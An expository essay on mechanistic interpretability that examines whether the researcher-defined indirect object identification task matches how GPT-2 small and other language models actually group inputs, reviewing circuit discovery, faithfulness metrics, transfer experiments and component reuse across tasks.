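# Finding the tasks a neural network itself distinguishes

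## Circuits, tasks and the example of indirect object identification

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. This gives developers a working system but doesn't tell them how it works. To find out, researchers usually choose a task, meaning a set of inputs they regard as instances of one problem, and then search the network for the parts that solve it.

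Researchers who work this way assume that the network groups its inputs roughly as they do, but it may not. It may run several different computations on inputs that a person would treat as one task, or a single computation on inputs that a person would treat as different tasks. The network's task decomposition is the grouping that follows from its own computation, and finding it is an open problem. Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized language models, and the best-studied case is indirect object identification, a task about two names in a sentence.

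### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next, it outputs a number called a logit. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient is the vector of the rates at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

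Between input and output, the model keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses vectors of 768 entries and has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. At the current position it forms a query vector, compares it with a key vector at this and every earlier position, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately,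 so it can't move information between positions. Heads are labeled by layer and index, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Since every part reads from the stream and adds to it, researchers can draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out a task. Researchers test the claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average over some reference inputs, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. The circuit is faithful if the network can still do the task when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and the share of the behaviour that remains measures how faithful it is.

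One ablation per component takes a long time in a large model, so many researchers compute an attribution score instead. Suppose a component has output $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on a reference input, and $m$ is whatever the researcher measures at the end. Then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass computes the derivative for every component, but the linear approximation can be poor where the true effect is nonlinear.

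### How the authors built the task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small. They chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and has a one-line solution: of the two names, predict the one that isn't the subject of the last clause. So they started with an algorithm that people already understood and searched for components that might implement it.

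The authors wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all one token long. They call the indirect object (Mary) IO and the subject (John) S, and they label the subject's two occurrences S1 and S2. Each template comes in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The Mary and John sentence is ABBA because its names are Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer. Swapping the first two names gives BABA.

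Wang and colleagues set the task's boundary by choosing its templates. They describe the task as one in which the subject gives an object to the indirect object, but in two of the fifteen templates the pair have "a long argument" and the subject then "said to" the other, with nothing given. This mismatch is harmless for a dataset, but it shows that they grouped the examples by their own sense of a family resemblance, which no one had yet checked against the model.

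The metric was the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 examples, it averages 3.56 and is positive 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the correct name is only 49%, so roughly half the probability goes to other tokens, and the logit difference includes only one of those tokens, the subject's name. A circuit that explains this metric therefore explains how the model picks between two names, but not necessarily why it expects a name there.

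The subtlest choice was probably the reference data for ablation. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. The paper therefore used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This distribution is called $p_{ABC}$. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved useful information, since they all contain a duplicated name. Each average was also taken within a single template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Mean ablation keeps what the reference sentences share with the IOI sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the rest. The machinery for working out that a name comes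 next therefore never appears in the circuit.

### One prompt, step by step

To find the circuit, the authors worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but along the direct path from one head to one destination they substituted the head's output on the matching $p_{ABC}$ sentence, and held the other heads fixed. If the logit difference dropped, that path mattered. They began with paths to the logits, then took the heads they had found as the new destinations, and so on back. This gave 26 heads in seven classes. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site has 28, but the paper lists 26.)

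| Class | Heads | What the heads do on an IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, record which token came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and write a similar pointer |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to S2 and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
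| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the Name Movers are absent |

One example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Before anything related to the task has happened, the Previous Token heads at "went" attend to "John" and add to the residual stream there a record that "John" came just before.

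The duplication becomes detectable at the second "John", where the Duplicate Token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position. The Induction heads detect the duplication indirectly. Earlier work on transformers had described their usual job, which is to continue a repeated pattern: after A B … A, they attend to B and predict it. Here they match the second "John" with the record stored at "went" and attend to "went", but their output serves as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred before. The authors did not work out how this repurposing comes about.

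At the final token, "to", the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the information that earlier heads wrote there. This information enters the queries of the Name Movers, which would otherwise attend to both names, and reduces their attention to "John". They then attend mostly to "Mary" (their average attention to the indirect object is 0.59) and copy that name, which raises its logit. The Negative Name Movers lower the same logit. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against large losses when the model is wrong.

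Patching in outputs from altered sentences separated two signals that pass through the S-Inhibition heads, one for the identity of the subject's name and one for its position. With $S_{pos}$ equal to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ equal to 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name signal, the logit difference was about $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position has the larger effect. Inverting it alone lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John" over "Mary". Adding longer prefixes to the sentence made no difference, so the position signal seems to be relative, a count of tokens back, which a person solving the sentence would be unlikely to mention.

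The circuit leaves out the MLP layers because the authors chose to study attention heads, the only parts that move information between tokens. However, ablating the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together brings it to −1.1. The authors also set the boundary of the backup class by hand. Ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of these, they kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers, and one of the others mainly copies the subject.

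### How well the circuit stands in for the model

$F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit when everything outside it is mean-ablated. Wang and colleagues found $F(M) = 3.56$ and $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$. The circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance with 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position.

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses for the task. If a model had two identical circuits in parallel, either alone would look faithful. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore adds a second criterion, completeness, which requires that removing any subset $K$ from the circuit $C$ leave performance $F$ similar to removing $K$ from the whole model $M$, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. There are far too many subsets to test them all. The difference was small for random subsets and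 for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so they showed that the circuit is incomplete but not what it lacks.

The last criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude heads that contribute nothing. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing this head as well changes the result. Every head passed, though a few had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

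A naïve circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, had a gap to the full model of 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's. So faithfulness on the IOI data does not single out one circuit. The naïve circuit was less complete when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses its account of the circuit to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the duplicated name, then duplicating both names should confuse it. To test this, the paper adds a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI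 sentences. In a control where the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%. The result supports the proposed mechanism. It also bears on the boundary of the task. To an English reader, the longer prompt is the same task with an irrelevant sentence added, but in the model the S-Inhibition heads now also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the original data and that the paper's analysis does not cover.

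### Automation and benchmarks

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) break this way of working into three steps. First, researchers observe a behaviour, build a dataset that elicits it and pick a metric. Second, they decide how finely to divide the network. Third, they patch activations repeatedly until only the parts that matter remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It starts at the output and goes through the incoming edges one at a time, overwriting each with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

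IOI was among the test tasks, and human choices affected the circuit ACDC found. With the logit difference as its objective, ACDC did not recover the negative heads, which is unsurprising because those heads lower the logit difference. With a measure of the whole output distribution, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues report that all the methods they compared are very sensitive to the corrupted data. They say researchers start from a chosen task because explaining a language model on all its inputs was intractable, and because a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. The second reason assumes that a behaviour that is clear to a person comes from one circuit in the model.

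Two years later Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, published a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. It has four tasks. IOI and arithmetic are there because researchers had studied them so much, and multiple-choice questions about coloured objects and grade-school science questions because they had not. People chose all four. MIB scores a circuit by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

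where $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated, so that 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the model. Rather than judge one circuit, the benchmark follows $f$ over circuits of many sizes.

Mueller and colleagues write that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent", and they say the same of the metric. If the counterfactual for an IOI sentence swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from simply producing the right name. Scores for GPT-2 small support this. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time in Wang and colleagues' data, gets 92% on MIB's version, where it has to generate the answer, and gets 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). All three tasks are called IOI, but their sentences differ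 as well as their scoring, so the scores don't measure the same quantity.

The task is still standard. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses it for convenience, since the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) takes the published head groups as its reference circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses twelve new templates on GPT-2 small and on five copies that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. The size of "the IOI circuit" depends on the criterion used to define it; by this paper's own criterion, three heads suffice in OpenAI's model and two in each of the copies, far fewer than the 26 in the published circuit.

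### The objection, and two questions

Arthur Conmy, who worked on both the IOI circuit and ACDC, later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which criticises this method. The paper distinguishes reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start from a human concept and look for parts that match. Circuit discovery aims at reverse engineering, but its first step, defining the task, is concept-based, and every later step depends on that definition. The paper cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's performance varies widely between examples of one task, so the circuit may fit the average but few of the individual cases. The version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adds that defining the task first may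 also produce spurious correlations. The paper suggests learning the task decomposition instead.

Sharkey and colleagues also object that researchers have chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. They call this streetlight interpretability, after the habit of searching where the light is good. Success on such tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary behaviour. They note that attempts to find arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

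In 2022, Wang and colleagues defended studying one well-defined task in one model by comparing it to biology, where research on a few convenient species teaches things of general value. That defence seems right for learning what attention heads can do. Backup heads and pointers are real discoveries even if IOI is an entirely artificial category. The defence is much weaker for learning how a network sorts its inputs, because researchers chose the examples for convenience and the network may not group them the same way.

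The 87% figure doesn't establish whether IOI groups inputs the way GPT-2 small does, because it compares two averages over fifteen templates and two word orders, and errors on individual sentences can cancel. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that the category could be too narrow as well as too broad. Several of the heads do similar work on random repeated tokens, without any names or gifts, and they remark that components are more likely to look redundant when one studies only a slice of a model's behaviour. The harder question is whether anyone can find the model's groups from its activations, gradients, attributions or weights, without choosing the groups beforehand.

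Knowing which inputs share a mechanism would help predict how the model will generalise. Test results for some inputs in a group would be evidence about the rest of the group, and we would know not to rely on them for inputs outside it. The same knowledge would help with removing a dangerous capability, such as helping to make bioweapons, while leaving related harmless ones intact. Sharkey and colleagues caution that capabilities may depend on large, overlapping mechanisms, so it may be impossible to remove one without affecting others, but it would be useful to know that before trying. They also describe mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that the model produced for abnormal reasons, even when the outputs look ordinary. This requires some notion of the normal mechanism for each type of input. If a person groups the inputs wrongly, the monitor will raise alarms over ordinary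 variation and miss a change of mechanism within a group that looks uniform.

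## Examples of one task that the network handles differently

A task such as IOI is too broad if the network uses one mechanism on some of its examples and another on the rest. The usual evidence for a circuit can't rule this out, because it is averaged over examples. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the published IOI circuit on one sentence at a time and found that it matches GPT-2 small on average but differs from it on many individual sentences. Even for the middle half of the sentences, the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered varied by up to 50 percentage points. For a few outliers, the share was tens of thousands of percent.

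Some invented numbers show how a good average can come from bad matches. Suppose the model and the circuit give these logit differences on four prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −20% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 86%, close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. But the circuit matches the model on only one of the four prompts, and on the first it picks the wrong name. Averaging the four percentages instead gives 133%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues also found that the average of the percentages was substantially higher than the ratio of the averages. The extreme outliers may come from prompts like the fourth, where the model barely prefers one name and the calculation therefore divides by a number close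 to zero.

A single mechanism could also produce this scatter, because ablation disturbs the network and could disrupt the mechanism more on some sentences than on others for incidental reasons. Better evidence for several mechanisms is that the circuit consistently recovered more on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences, where the indirect object's name comes first.

### One circuit for two tasks

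High faithfulness would still be good evidence of a single mechanism if a circuit could be faithful to only one mechanism at a time. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using datasets they had deliberately mixed. The four tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them.

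To find circuits, they mostly used EAP-IG, which scores each connection using a derivative averaged over several points between the reference input and the prompt. They averaged these scores over the dataset and kept the top 5% of connections. They measured faithfulness as MIB does, where a circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. By this test, the model handles the two tasks differently. But when Rai and colleagues ran the same procedure on an even mixture of the two tasks, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the entity-binding circuit.

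The mixed circuit seems to be a merger of the other two. Of its connections, 28% occur in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million connections at this level of detail, so a 5% budget allows about 50,000, which is probably why both circuits fit. The mixture doesn't have to be even. When IOI made up only 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit for GPT-2 small reached 88% of the IOI score of a dedicated circuit.

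The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tried with EAP-IG. With EAP, a cruder version of the method, it held for seven of nine. In one of the two exceptions, addition with entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Circuit discovery can therefore merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the score, though it doesn't always do so.

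### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

A single circuit can hide a mixture of two tasks, so it could also hide differences in how the network handles examples of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the vocabulary while keeping what they regarded as the same problem. IOI, for instance, had variants with a third person, with the passive voice and with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one of these respects.

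Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts of variant $j$, and $f$ faithfulness. The shortfall when $C_i$ moves to variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

The standard for comparison is the circuit that the same method finds on variant $j$ itself, which is fairer than requiring a perfect score. A shortfall counted as a failure only if it exceeded a noise floor, which Rai and colleagues estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how far apart two scores for the same circuit could be. The median floor was 5.6 points out of 100.

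Over three models (GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba), this gave 136 usable pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. In three of them, each from a different model, replacing names with letters broke transfer in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for letters, which in turn scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names. Difficulty can't explain this, since all three models answer nearly every prompt of both kinds correctly. However, the letter prompts also end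 in "Person" instead of "to", so the model has to produce its answer from a different last word.

Not all seven cases are this clear. In Qwen, one entity-binding pair was included with a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction, only slightly above the floor of 5.3.

One-way transfer is much more common and harder to interpret. Suppose the circuit for variant A works on variant B, but B's circuit fails on A. B's circuit then lacks something that A needs, but this doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. A may just need an extra step, such as keeping track of a third person. The two variants may also use different mechanisms that share some parts, and Rai and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish these cases. Their mixing experiment suggests a third possibility, that A's prompts are a mixture and some of them use B's mechanism.

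The scoring adds to the difficulty, because the test only counts low scores as failures. In Qwen, the circuit for prompts that ask about the last of eight boxes scored 1.22 on prompts that ask about the first, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.80. This counts as successful transfer, although 1.22 is about as far from the full model's score as 0.80 is. In the other direction, transfer clearly failed: the first-box circuit scored 0.27 on last-box prompts, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.93.

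The entity-binding results also suggest that there may be no sharp boundary between mechanisms. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring box positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and last positions. Low overlap alone would be weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because quite different circuits can be faithful on the same examples, but transfer weakened with distance in the same way. One could group the positions into two mechanisms or five, and neither choice would be obviously right.

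The boundaries don't reliably follow grammar either. In Llama, the only IOI pair that transferred both ways was ABBA sentences and passive sentences such as "John was given a drink by", where the expected answer is again "Mary". Mary gives the drink in the passive sentence, so she isn't an indirect object. Llama's circuits for these two kinds of sentence are nearly interchangeable, unlike its circuits for names and for letters.

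### One circuit for each prompt

Rai and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so their transfer test could only find divisions they had thought of. They also tried to find groups without labels by clustering attribution scores. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and looked at which circuits were alike.

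Their method explains why an attention head attends where it does. Before normalisation, the attention score between the current position $d$ and an earlier position $s$ is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this into a sum:

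$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s).$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the current position with a direction $v_k$ at the earlier one, and $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the pairing. A term contributes to the score when the two vectors have components along their respective directions. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so Franco and colleagues could calculate how much each component contributes through each direction. They call such a contribution a signal. They removed signals in order of their estimated effect on the attention weight, largest first, until the weight fell below a threshold. The trace keeps the removed signals. They then repeated the procedure on the heads that had sent those signals, working back through the network.

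All of this takes one run of the model and no reference sentence, so the researchers' choice of reference can't shape the circuit.

Franco and colleagues used IOI prompts with both name orders and fifteen wordings, and kept those that the model answered correctly. They treated each circuit as a set of connections labelled with their signal directions, measured the distance between two circuits by the share of labelled connections that they did not have in common, and merged similar circuits into clusters. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording made no clear difference within either. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. Probably no one could have worked out either division from the sentences alone.

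In GPT-2 small, the clusters differ mostly in the signals the heads receive. Many of the signals are the same in both, and in both the Name Mover head 9.9 copies the answer to the output, but the signals that reach 9.9 at the last token are very different. In one BABA prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack then gives something away, so the answer is "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This can't work on an ABBA prompt, where the answer is the first item. There the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

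These descriptions are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them from text that activates each signal, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical check that the description fits. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so it leaves out part of each circuit.

Even so, three methods support the same division. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit recovers more on BABA sentences, and Franco and colleagues found two clusters. In Rai and colleagues' data for GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit scores only 0.52 on BABA sentences, while the BABA circuit scores 0.85. But on ABBA sentences the BABA circuit scores 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59, so the two can't be wholly separate. Most likely, GPT-2 small has one way of copying a name and at least two ways of determining which name to copy.

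The same pattern of shared heads and different signals appears across languages. Franco and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. By this measure, a Spanish ABBA sentence is closer to an English ABBA sentence than to a Spanish BABA one.

### Repeating the other name

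Sentences that repeat both names should confuse a model that works by avoiding the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues tested them only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested them on the circuit. They added the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, and in another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench".

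| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model gets less sure of the answer, but the circuit hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits, so it isn't good evidence that the circuit generalises well. Researchers isolate the circuit by ablating every path outside it, which leaves the second "John" as the only word that can reach the final position through the heads that detect repetition. The information that "Mary" was also repeated does not reach that position, so the circuit always suppresses "John", which happens to be right. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

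Searching for new circuits on the altered sentences was more informative. The new circuits reused every head of the original circuit and added connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections was 92% with two Marys and 85% with three. This is good evidence against separate mechanisms, at least if a mechanism is a set of heads.

But Franco and colleagues' results show why a list of heads may not be enough. ABBA and BABA sentences also share the main heads, but the signals between those heads differ. Whether IOI is one task for GPT-2 small therefore depends partly on whether we compare heads or signals. The model treats IOI with one or two Marys as much the same task if we compare the heads it uses, but it treats even the original dataset as two tasks if we compare the signals.

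### The sentences the model gets wrong

The network's mistakes might also reveal a second mechanism. On 100,000 ordinary IOI sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures how often the published circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. With mean ablation, the circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Three circuits found by automated methods did somewhat better or worse, and the best reproduced 41.7% of the errors.

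Errors make up less than 1% of the data, so they barely affect an average. The published circuit still scored 0.956 on normalised logit difference. The gap remained when errors were compared with correct answers that were equally close, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because errors are near-ties that any small disturbance could flip.

They then searched for heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 outputs, each from one head at one position, raised the share of reproduced errors on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions reached a median of 29.3%.

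These additions mostly caused errors by giving the original heads information that the published circuit leaves out, rather than by acting as a second mechanism that overrules the first. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 120 of these, feeding the altered output of the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers in the original circuit was enough to produce the wrong name. Part of the missing information was about the object. Replacing what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases.

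That is surprising, because the object is supposed to be irrelevant to the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a much larger effect of the same sort. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts in which someone gives away "the keys", and on 7.5% of prompts with one of seven other objects. The two experiments' error rates aren't comparable, because this one let the model produce any word and counted everything except the right name as a failure. After "the keys to", the model may often have produced "the" rather than the wrong name. If so, the keys prompts would belong with a different problem, deciding whether a name comes next at all, and wouldn't reveal a second way of picking a name.

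### Several mechanisms at once

A model can use different mechanisms on different examples, but it can also use several on a single example. Rai and colleagues cite two studies that seem to have found this in tasks that Rai and colleagues also use. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than one algorithm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding, where earlier work had identified a single circuit.

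The arithmetic result can be true even though addition transferred very well in the transfer experiment. No circuit scored below 0.90 on any other variant, and the two one-way failures were shortfalls of a few points. If every phrasing of addition uses the same collection of heuristics in roughly the same proportions, the circuits for two phrasings will contain the same collection and transfer easily. The heuristics would differ from one sum to another, but the researchers varied the wording. Successful transfer between variants therefore doesn't prove that either variant has a single mechanism.

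Entity binding raises a different problem. If three mechanisms interact on the same prompt, sorting prompts into three groups won't separate the mechanisms. At most, one could say how much each mechanism contributes to each prompt, which would fit the gradual change that Rai and colleagues found from the first box to the last.

### Circuits and their datasets

A defender of circuit research could reply that a circuit is meant to explain only its dataset. Wang and colleagues defined IOI by a particular distribution of sentences, so a failure on letters or on three people would be outside what their circuit was meant to explain.

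Miller and colleagues give reasons to go further than this reply. They studied a tiny transformer that they had compiled from code, so they knew what program it ran. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But it does count as part of the circuit if the test is to replace its value with zero, because that destroys the position information. Neither answer is wrong, so even for a fixed set of prompts, there is no best circuit until someone specifies how to ablate and what to measure.

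The reply accounts for most of the transfer failures individually. It also means that a low score on a new variant is no reason to call the original circuit false. But it doesn't account for differences within the original dataset. Wang and colleagues' data already included both ABBA and BABA sentences, as well as the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

The reply also fits badly with how researchers use circuits. Wang and colleagues listed the heads and then used their account to predict what would happen when both names are repeated. Such an account covers sentences in general, and it can be wrong about them. If researchers withdraw every claim beyond the original distribution, they can no longer use the circuit to predict what the model will do on new inputs, which is most of its value for anyone worried about how a model will behave after deployment.

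Finally, the reply would also justify treating unrelated tasks as one. The circuit for addition mixed with entity binding is good relative to its own dataset, with scores of 0.92 and 0.70, but nobody would conclude that addition and entity binding are one task for Llama. The IOI circuit's 87% is the same kind of evidence, so the case for treating IOI as one task must rest on something other than faithfulness.

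## Different tasks that the network handles with the same components

A researcher-defined task can also be too narrow. GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary web text, and it may have no mechanism specific to IOI. It may complete IOI prompts using only general mechanisms for detecting repetition and copying words. The network's own task would then be something like choosing one of several candidates in the prompt, and IOI would be an arbitrary subset of that task.

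### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task that involves no names or giving. A prompt might put a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and ask for the colour of the pencil. The prompt starts with a solved example so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 small did poorly at this task, so the researchers used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has the same kind of IOI circuit as GPT-2 small. On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but named the right one only 49.6% of the time.

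Path patching on both tasks gave circuits that begin and end in the same way but differ in the middle. Duplicate Token and Induction heads first detect a repeated word, which is the subject's name in IOI and "pencil" in Colored Objects. At the last position, mover heads copy one of the candidates to the output. Between these steps, inhibition heads in IOI steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads instead bring information about the object in the question to the last position, which steers the movers towards that object's colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

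To compare the circuits, they kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the search. The two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other circuit.

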